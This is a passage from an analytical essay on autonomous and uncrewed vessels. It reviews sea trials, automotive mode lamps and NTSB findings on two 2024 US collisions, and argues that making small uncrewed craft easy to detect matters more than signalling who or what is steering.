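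*Automation transparency in the maritime domain* (2022), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, used virtual reality to test outward-facing displays on people playing leisure boaters and ferry passengers. It concluded that people need more information about an autonomous vessel than about a conventional one, and that displays should show both the vessel's status and its intentions. The thesis describes the results as promising but in need of confirmation by physical experiments. In virtual reality, the boat does not roll, no sunlight falls on the display, and participants know that the display is being tested.

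Designers at the university then worked out how a small city ferry could do this. *Automation transparency* (2023) presents their design, in which displays, lights and moving panels would show the ferry's state and planned actions to nearby boats and people on the quay. Moving panels are unusual on a vessel and might be easier to notice in daylight than a lamp. The design suits a ferry that meets people at a few tens of metres, but an officer two miles away would not be able to see the signals.

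Trondheim also offered a good opportunity to test such displays on real traffic. In September and October 2022, the university's autonomous ferry milliAmpere2 carried the public across a 100-metre stretch of water. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) reports almost 500 trips and more than 1,500 passengers in three weeks. A person stayed on board throughout, as Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU trials world’s first urban autonomous passenger ferry* explained beforehand.

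The researchers collected data on how passengers and safety operators perceived trust and safety. Both groups were on the ferry, so their answers can't show what a kayaker alongside thought the ferry was about to do. A boater who saw someone on board could also reasonably have assumed that this person was in charge.

The organisers could have gathered some of the missing evidence simply by switching on a mode signal for a randomly chosen half of the 500 trips. If another boat had come close on 100 of the trips, they would have had about 50 encounters with the signal and 50 without. If passing distances had a standard deviation of 20 metres, they would probably have detected an average difference of 11 metres or more. They would also have needed to interview some of the boaters, because people might keep further away out of caution, confusion or a wish to take photographs.

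### What other traffic learned in the sea trials

In 2019 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee approved voluntary interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships (MSC.1/Circ.1604). Under these, organisers should take reasonable steps to inform third parties whom a trial might affect, but organisers and the authorities largely decide how. For example, a port might issue a notice to mariners, or the traffic service might tell ships by radio.

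Announcing a sea trial in advance is right for safety but makes the results harder to interpret. If a port announces that a coaster will be under software control on Tuesday, officers who read the notice may keep further away, while those who missed it will treat the coaster as usual. The organisers can't separate the two groups unless they find out who knew. An escort boat causes a bigger problem, since other vessels may be keeping clear of the escort rather than the coaster.

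Japan has run the largest programme, MEGURI 2040, funded by the Nippon Foundation. Haynes Boone's *Autonomous vessels recent developments* describes two of its first voyages, both in January 2022. The car ferry Soleil covered 240 kilometres in seven hours, including leaving and entering port, at an average of about 18 knots. A week later, the container ship Mikage sailed from Tsuruga to Sakai.

A third ship, Suzaku, made a round trip between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay that February and March, through some of the busiest water in the world. Orca AI, the Israeli company that supplied its automated look-out, said the ship had made 107 manoeuvres to avoid collisions without human help. The count does not show how other crews reacted. Some may have thought that Suzaku turned late, or changed course themselves because they were unsure of it.

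The second stage of MEGURI 2040 uses two remote operations centres and four vessels: a small passenger ferry, two container ships and a cargo ship that carries vehicles and trailers. The vessels sail regular routes, so the same local crews will meet them repeatedly, and researchers could study whether those crews grow used to autonomous ships or start to exploit them. The programme does not appear to have published anything on what other crews were shown or told in either stage, or on how they reacted.

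The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland went into commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard. It could be a good test case, because its short route passes many of the kayaks and pleasure boats that Porathe worried about. But with a crew on the bridge, kayakers are right to expect a human look-out. The ship is also famous and easy to recognise, so local people know what it is without any lamp. Its owner, Yara, and the technology company Kongsberg do not seem to have published data on how other boats behave around it.

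In August 2026, Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority announced trials of autonomous and remote operations in port waters with Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company. CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) covers the announcement and describes no encounters. At the same safety event, Singapore also launched confidential reporting of near misses. This could collect the accounts that other trials lack if the reporting form includes questions about whether the other vessel was autonomous and whether the person reporting knew this at the time.

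The U.S. Coast Guard operated six Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026. These uncrewed craft are 33 feet (10 metres) long and sail by wind, with a small electric motor in reserve. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that they carry radar, an AIS transceiver, weather instruments and a camera, and that people in control centres across three time zones pilot them day and night. A light that meant "software is steering" might therefore stay off all season, even though nobody is aboard.

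The article describes AIS but mentions no special light, AIS text or notice to mariners, and no encounters with other boats. The six craft must have met many other vessels during seven months in waters that yachts, anglers and ore carriers also use. The Coast Guard plans another test period in spring 2027 and would be well placed to study these encounters, since it monitors the traffic and receives boaters' complaints.

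The most detailed public account of an encounter still comes from outside these trials, in the confidential report to CHIRP from a ship in the North Atlantic that had to turn twice for a small autonomous craft. The crew reported the encounter because the craft had surprised them. Such reports are useful but biased evidence, since crews have little reason to report an autonomous vessel that behaves normally.

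### Turquoise lamps on cars

Carmakers have already put a comparable signal on the road. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, recommends a blue-green lamp for cars that are driving themselves. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for its Drive Pilot system, which drives on certain motorways while the person behind the wheel stays ready to take over. California's approval covered test cars for an initial two years, while Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. The authorities in Germany have since allowed the company to test the lamps in that country.

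The lamp on these cars is lit while software is driving, even with somebody in the driver's seat, and Porathe gives his purple light the same meaning. The car lamp also shows police that a driver watching a film may be doing so legally. This reason for having a lamp does not apply at sea, because nobody on another ship has to check whether an officer of the watch is paying attention. Turquoise is also a doubtful choice for ships, because it could look like a green sidelight from a distance.

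Road experiments on how people react have had mixed results. In 2016 Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver in a car-seat costume and studied 67 people who encountered the car at a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but mostly dealt with the car without trouble, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. As with Baldvinsson's navigators, the vehicle's behaviour seems to have caused more difficulty than the apparent lack of a driver.

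There is also some evidence that drivers take advantage of automated cars. In a Dutch field test with 18 drivers, which Soni and colleagues published in 2022, people pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car that they believed was driving itself. In 2016 Volvo said that it would leave the self-driving cars in a planned London trial unmarked, because one of its engineers was sure that people would challenge marked ones, for example by braking hard in front of them. In Arizona, residents threw stones at Waymo's self-driving vans and tried to force them off the road. They could recognise the vans by their sensors and company markings, without needing a lamp to identify them.

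The Dutch result points towards smaller margins and the Portuguese simulator result towards larger ones. Differences between roads and the sea could explain this. A driver who pulls out early at a junction saves several seconds and can count on the other car's brakes. A large ship may need a mile or more to stop, so crossing its bow is much riskier, whoever is steering. Most drivers also know how automated cars are supposed to behave, or think they do, while the Portuguese participants were largely unfamiliar with autonomous ships.

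The road evidence is probably most relevant to harbours and rivers, where small, agile boats meet slow autonomous ferries at close range. The same people pass every day, so a skipper could learn within weeks that the ferry always stops. The evidence is much less relevant to merchant ships meeting offshore, because their officers have several minutes to decide, could lose their licences over a bad decision, and may never meet the same ship again.

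## What two collisions in the United States show

Accident reports show what happened when people met real uncrewed craft in ordinary traffic, which surveys and simulators cannot. In August 2024, two uncrewed boats, each about 16 feet (4.9 metres) long, collided with pleasure craft in the United States, one in Baltimore and the other three days later on Lake Erie. A signal showing who or what was steering would probably not have prevented either collision, because in Baltimore nobody was properly watching where the uncrewed boat was going, and on Lake Erie the pleasure craft's operator never saw the uncrewed boat.

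### Baltimore, 7 August 2024

The first boat, VICAR 602, was running loops at six knots with its collision-avoidance system switched off. Two people were supposed to be watching it, but one was away from his post. The boat hit a rowing scull, a light, narrow racing boat, and cut it in half.

An operator may have a good reason to switch off an avoidance system, such as to stop it interrupting a pattern the boat has to follow during a test. But people then have to avoid collisions themselves, and one person looking away is enough to leave part of the water unwatched. At six knots, a boat covers 93 metres in half a minute.

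The investigators also found that VICAR 602 lacked the markings that voluntary American guidance recommends for uncrewed craft, so people on other boats would probably have assumed that somebody was aboard. The investigators did not list the missing markings as a cause of the collision. This is reasonable, because a marked boat with no avoidance system and a gap in its watch would have followed the same path.

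The missing markings could still have mattered to somebody else. A motorboat skipper who saw VICAR 602 approaching might have held course, expecting a helmsman to turn at the last moment. If VICAR 602 had been marked, the skipper might have moved away sooner.

The U.S. Coast Guard responded to the case in 2026 by issuing Findings of Concern, notices that alert owners and operators to hazards its investigators have identified. These notices are advisory. An operator breaks no rule by ignoring one or by leaving off the recommended markings.

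### Lake Erie, 10 August 2024

The second boat was an SP-48, a fibreglass craft shaped like a surfboard, which NOAA was using for research. It was about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, on a route that larger pleasure boats often take. According to WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*, researchers had planned to guide it towards the shore on Sunday morning to collect water samples and look for harmful algae. The collision happened on Saturday evening, when the craft only had to hold its position.

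It did this in "adapted hold" mode, returning to preset waypoints by itself if it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). A remote pilot was monitoring it from home, with its navigation cameras and video recording turned off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called this monitoring passive and found it insufficient for an area with so many pleasure boats.

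At about 19:12, an hour before sunset, a 45-foot (14-metre) motor yacht ran over the craft at about 20 knots. The yacht heeled sharply and threw its operator to the deck. He got up, took the wheel and pulled both throttles to stop. The SP-48 broke up under the hull and jammed in the starboard propeller pod. The operator had minor injuries, the yacht needed about $100,000 of repairs, and NOAA lost a craft worth about $186,000.

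The yacht's operator had six decades of boating experience and had completed several safety courses, but he was relying entirely on his eyes, and no electronic warning could have reached him. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the yacht had no AIS, that its radar mast was down, and that the operator was not monitoring the VHF radio or a chart plotter. The Maritime Executive reports instead that the AIS, radar and plotter were not turned on, which it says was legal for a boat of that size.

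The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have shown the yacht's operator the SP-48's position and movement, which implies that the SP-48 was transmitting. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that NTSB investigators thought the radar or AIS typically used on local pleasure boats was unlikely to detect it. Both can be true if few of those boats carry an AIS receiver or keep one switched on. The NTSB also concluded that a fibreglass hull would probably return only a weak radar echo.

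The craft could not make a warning sound. The rules did not require lights that early in the evening, though the Coast Guard later asked about the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system, according to an incident log by NOAA (2024). About a foot (30 centimetres) of hull was visible, in waves of about three feet.

If the waves were 20 metres apart and the operator's eyes were three metres above the water, the next crest would have hidden the yacht whenever the craft sank into a trough, until the yacht was about 50 metres away, or five seconds from impact. Further out, the operator could have seen the yacht only briefly from the crests, about every three and a half seconds. An operator who glanced at the instruments or scanned the horizon could easily have missed it each time.

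The SP-48 could hold its position without help, but it could not assess traffic or move out of the way on its own. The investigators concluded that its poor visibility and inadequate monitoring effectively left it without a proper look-out. The remote pilot might have had time to act if the cameras had been on. A vessel at 20 knots takes 90 seconds to cover half a mile, and even a craft moving at two knots covers ten metres in ten seconds, which is enough to get clear of a yacht's bow.

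### Six recommendations

The NTSB summed up the craft's shortcomings by saying that its "visual, electronic, and auditory perceptibility were inadequate". Its report in October 2026 made six recommendations, which Swanson lists. It asked the Coast Guard to:

1. establish national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance;
2. incorporate them into federal regulations.

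It asked NOAA to:

3. require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate;
4. test whether other boaters can detect them;
5. require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.

Finally, it asked SeaTrac Systems, the manufacturer, to:

6. redesign the SP-48, as far as practicable, to make it easier to see.

None of these recommendations is for a signal that shows who or what is steering. Mode appears only in the fifth, where it determines how closely the operator should watch the craft. The NTSB evidently thought mode mattered to the people running the craft, but it did not ask them to tell anyone else which mode the craft was in.

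The fourth recommendation may prove the most useful because it concerns how visible the craft actually is. A craft could have bright paint, reflectors and AIS and still be nearly invisible in a short, steep sea. To test for this, NOAA could anchor an SP-48 somewhere in a square mile of choppy water, ask local boaters to drive through at 20 knots without telling them where it is, and record how far away they first notice it.

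When the yacht hit the SP-48, the Coast Guard had a draft circular on best practices from September 2020 and a draft internal instruction on autonomous and remotely controlled vessels from July 2021. Swanson quotes the NTSB as saying that the Coast Guard had published neither by the time the accident report appeared. The Coast Guard's 2026 guidance for captains of the port suggests asking operators about markings and control modes but requires neither.

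The NTSB also found no industry-wide standards for how easily others should be able to detect such craft in American inland and territorial waters, or for how the craft should avoid collisions. Britain has some rules for remotely operated craft less than 4.5 metres long, but these would not cover the SP-48, which is about 4.8 metres long.

### Would a signal have made a difference?

People who want autonomous ships to show their control state might hope that these accidents support them. The table estimates the effect that various changes would probably have had on each accident.

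| Change | Baltimore | Lake Erie |
|---|---|---|
| A light for software control | Little use to a rower facing aft | Visible too late in daylight |
| "UNCREWED" painted on the hull | Useful only if the rower looked round in time | Waves would often have hidden it |
| A message by AIS or VHF | A scull would not normally have a receiver | The yacht was not receiving anything |
| A horn | Could have worked if someone had sounded it | Doubtful over the yacht's engines |
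| A bright flag on a tall pole | Useful only if the rower looked round | Probably enough |
| An attentive person able to stop or move the craft | Probably enough | Probably enough |

A rower faces the stern and has to look over one shoulder to see ahead. If the rower looked round every 30 seconds and the two boats were heading towards each other at six knots each, the gap between them would shrink by about 185 metres between glances. That is also roughly the greatest distance at which a person can read letters 30 centimetres high. The rower might have had one chance to read the word, at speed and probably from an angle, and a purple lamp would have been no easier to notice.

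The loops would have made the boat's movements harder for a rower to predict. On a circular loop 100 metres across, a boat at six knots faces the opposite way after 51 seconds. A rower could look round, see it heading away and find it coming straight at the scull two glances later. Knowing about the loop would have been more useful than knowing that a program was steering. The simplest way to tell rowers would have been to warn the local clubs before the test or mark off the area with buoys, although neither would have reached everyone.

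The wording of a mark could also have done harm. A rower who read "AUTONOMOUS" on VICAR 602 might reasonably have expected it to detect the scull and turn, but its avoidance system was off. "UNCREWED" is safer because it doesn't imply that the boat will avoid others. A lamp connected to the steering program could have misled people in the same way as "AUTONOMOUS", because it would have stayed lit whether or not the program could avoid anybody.

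A mode signal would have been misleading on the SP-48 too. Software was holding it in place, so a light that came on whenever a program moved the rudder would have been lit. Porathe's purple light would probably have been off, because this program made no decisions about traffic. A signal with a "remote operator" setting might have displayed that setting, which would have suggested that the pilot was watching the water even though the cameras were off.

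Even an accurate lamp would have been almost invisible in daylight. A lamp that can be seen from three miles away at night is visible by day from only about 110 metres, a distance that a vessel at 20 knots covers in 11 seconds. In that time, the operator would have had to notice a point of light near the water, between waves.

Those 11 seconds would still have been enough for the operator to avoid the craft if he had noticed it. The yacht had to shift its track by about ten metres to miss a craft this small. If he had seen it from 110 metres away and taken three seconds to react, a turn of about seven degrees would have avoided the collision, ignoring the time the yacht takes to swing. Two large ships need several minutes' notice to pass a mile apart, but the yacht's operator needed only a few seconds' notice that something was in the water.

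A bright flag 60 centimetres across, on a two-metre pole, would probably have given the operator that notice. The top of the pole would have stayed more than a metre above the crests even with the craft in a trough. In clear air, a person can just make out an object of that size as a dot at one mile, and the yacht would have taken three minutes to cover that distance. The operator would probably not have noticed the flag so early, but he did not need the full three minutes. A pole also catches the wind, so the craft would have to use more power to hold its position.

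A horn would have worked better in Baltimore, because people can hear one whichever way they are facing. A small vessel's whistle has a nominal range of half a mile, and a rower has no engine to drown it out. The watcher at his post could have sounded a horn if he had noticed the scull and the danger, although stopping the boat would have been better still. The SP-48 had its cameras off and no program to assess traffic, so it had no way to detect when a horn was needed. Sounding one every minute all night would have annoyed people along the shore, and the yacht's operator might still not have heard it.

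Radio has the longest range of these methods, but it would not have helped in either collision. An AIS message from the SP-48 could have given its position, its 150-foot radius and the fact that it could not avoid traffic. This would have been the most informative signal, but only to a boat receiving AIS. If the yacht had carried a working receiver, an ordinary AIS position would have been enough. A Class B set that is hardly moving transmits every three minutes, so a yacht that picked it up from five miles away would have received about five reports before reaching it.

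Both accidents involved failures to keep a look-out, which COLREG already requires, and this gives some support to those who want no special signal. But they cannot argue that the SP-48 should have been treated like any other boat of its size. By day, the rules require almost no visible signal from a boat under 12 metres. That works tolerably well for a kayak because the kayaker's head and shoulders are visible above the waves, and the kayaker can wave a paddle, shout or get out of the way. Removing the person from such a small craft removes most of what other people would have seen, so the designer has to replace it with something, which need not indicate who is steering.

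### Being detected and being understood

The two accidents suggest a distinction between two qualities that discussions of mode signals often conflate. Perceptibility is how easily other mariners can detect a vessel by sight, sound, radar or radio. Legibility of mode is how easily they can tell, once they have detected it, whether a crew, a remote operator or software is in control. A vessel can have one without the other. Mariners can easily detect a container ship from miles away but can't tell that software is controlling it. A surfboard-shaped craft with "UNCREWED" along its side is hard to detect at 500 metres, although its mode is legible at 50.

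People can't read a mode signal on a vessel they haven't detected, so one on the SP-48 would have been useful only if it had also made the craft easier to see. A flashing lamp on a two-metre pole might have done that, but a plain flag on the same pole would have worked about as well. If a light would have prevented a collision simply by being bright, the accident is a reason to make craft easier to see, but it isn't evidence about what a new light should mean.

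Once a boater has seen a small craft, knowing that it is uncrewed can still help. A low, drifting hull looks rather like a lost paddleboard, and a conscientious skipper might approach it and start searching for its owner. Painting "uncrewed" on the hull would prevent that, and it would also have helped on shore. The yacht and the SP-48 were still stuck together after the tow, and WTOL reports that several agencies responded to an unknown watercraft under a boat in a harbour before NOAA claimed it. The owner's name and telephone number, displayed where people could find them, would have saved those agencies some trouble.

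Vessels with people aboard also fail to detect each other. In 2022 the Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser and a small open boat, both with people aboard, had a fatal collision off Puerto Rico. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) attributes the collision to the failure of those on both vessels to keep a proper look-out, and encourages small boats to use radar reflectors. A reflector would suit an SP-48 equally well, although it would not have helped against a yacht whose radar was off.

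### Other collisions

The few other accidents on public record mostly support the same conclusion. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes one near an offshore wind farm. The crew of a boat that carries technicians to the turbines were heading into the sun's reflection and did not see a low uncrewed craft ahead. The glare would also have hidden a lamp of any colour. The uncrewed craft sank at once, and the crewed boat reached a nearby port but needed significant repairs.

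CHIRP doubted that the crew were using radar and AIS effectively, and thought they should have slowed down when the glare was so bad. It also said that uncrewed craft must transmit on AIS as crewed vessels do. SOLAS requires this only of much larger ships, so for a small craft the requirement would have to come from national rules or a condition of its approval. CHIRP also wanted people working around wind farms to be told about uncrewed craft until these become routine, and suggested that regulators consider mandatory tracking or notification. These measures would mainly announce the craft's presence, and only incidentally its mode.

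Two accidents in American naval programmes in 2025 involved people who knew that the boats were uncrewed. In June, someone mistakenly sent a command that started the engine of a drone boat under tow. The drone boat accelerated and capsized a support boat, whose skipper was thrown into the water but unhurt. The skipper needed to know that the engine could start. A light indicating software control would not have shown this, especially as a person had sent the command.

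The other happened in July off California, where one drone boat ran over the foredeck of another that had stopped unexpectedly, while operators were trying to diagnose a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says it appears to be the first high-profile accident of its kind. Nobody was aboard either boat to interpret a signal lamp. A radio message saying "stopped, cannot manoeuvre" might have helped if the moving boat's software was designed to receive and act on it. The collision is one of the better arguments for machine-readable signals, but the message would need to convey that the boat could not move, regardless of who or what was in control.

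The incident that comes closest to supporting a mode signal did not end in a collision. The ship in the North Atlantic that turned twice for a small autonomous craft had detected it in good time, but the ship's officer then misjudged what the craft would do. A warning that the craft was about to speed up would still have been more useful than a mode signal.

### From small boats to ships

Two accidents are too few to show how often a mode signal would help. Even if a signal would have prevented neither, and the two were a random sample of collisions involving uncrewed craft, a signal could still prevent as many as 78% of such collisions. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of drawing two that it would not have prevented. The sample was also not random, because both collisions came to investigators' attention, and both were with pleasure boats in American waters.

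They also leave out every encounter in which a mariner saw an uncrewed craft and misunderstood it, but no accident followed. A mode signal would be most likely to matter in those encounters, and hardly anyone reports them. A record made up of collisions with low, hard-to-see boats will make visibility look like the main problem.

The difference in size limits the comparison even more. Both boats were far below the 500 gross tonnage at which the IMO's Code starts to apply. On flat water, a hull that shows 30 centimetres above the surface looks like a dot at about half a mile, while a container ship's hull and superstructure are visible from many miles away. The ship also has a strong radar echo, bright masthead lights and AIS. Another ship's officer will nearly always know it is there and can be unsure only about what it will do. The SP-48 accident provides almost no evidence on that question,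 because its operator never considered it.

Investigators have had few chances to study the question on large ships. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has testified that autonomous ship technologies are developing quickly but are not widely used, and that such ships could improve safety by reducing human error. In both American collisions, the people supervising the craft made the errors, by leaving a post and by leaving cameras off, so removing the crew had shifted the opportunity for error to people ashore.

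The Baltimore collision is probably more relevant to large ships than the one on Lake Erie. An operator can switch off the avoidance system on an 80-metre ship just as on a 16-foot boat, and a supervisor ashore can be away from the screen. The rower would then face a vessel that takes far longer to stop. If the ship carried a light to signal software control, the light would be shining as usual, and a rower who had learned to trust such ships might be slower to get out of the way.
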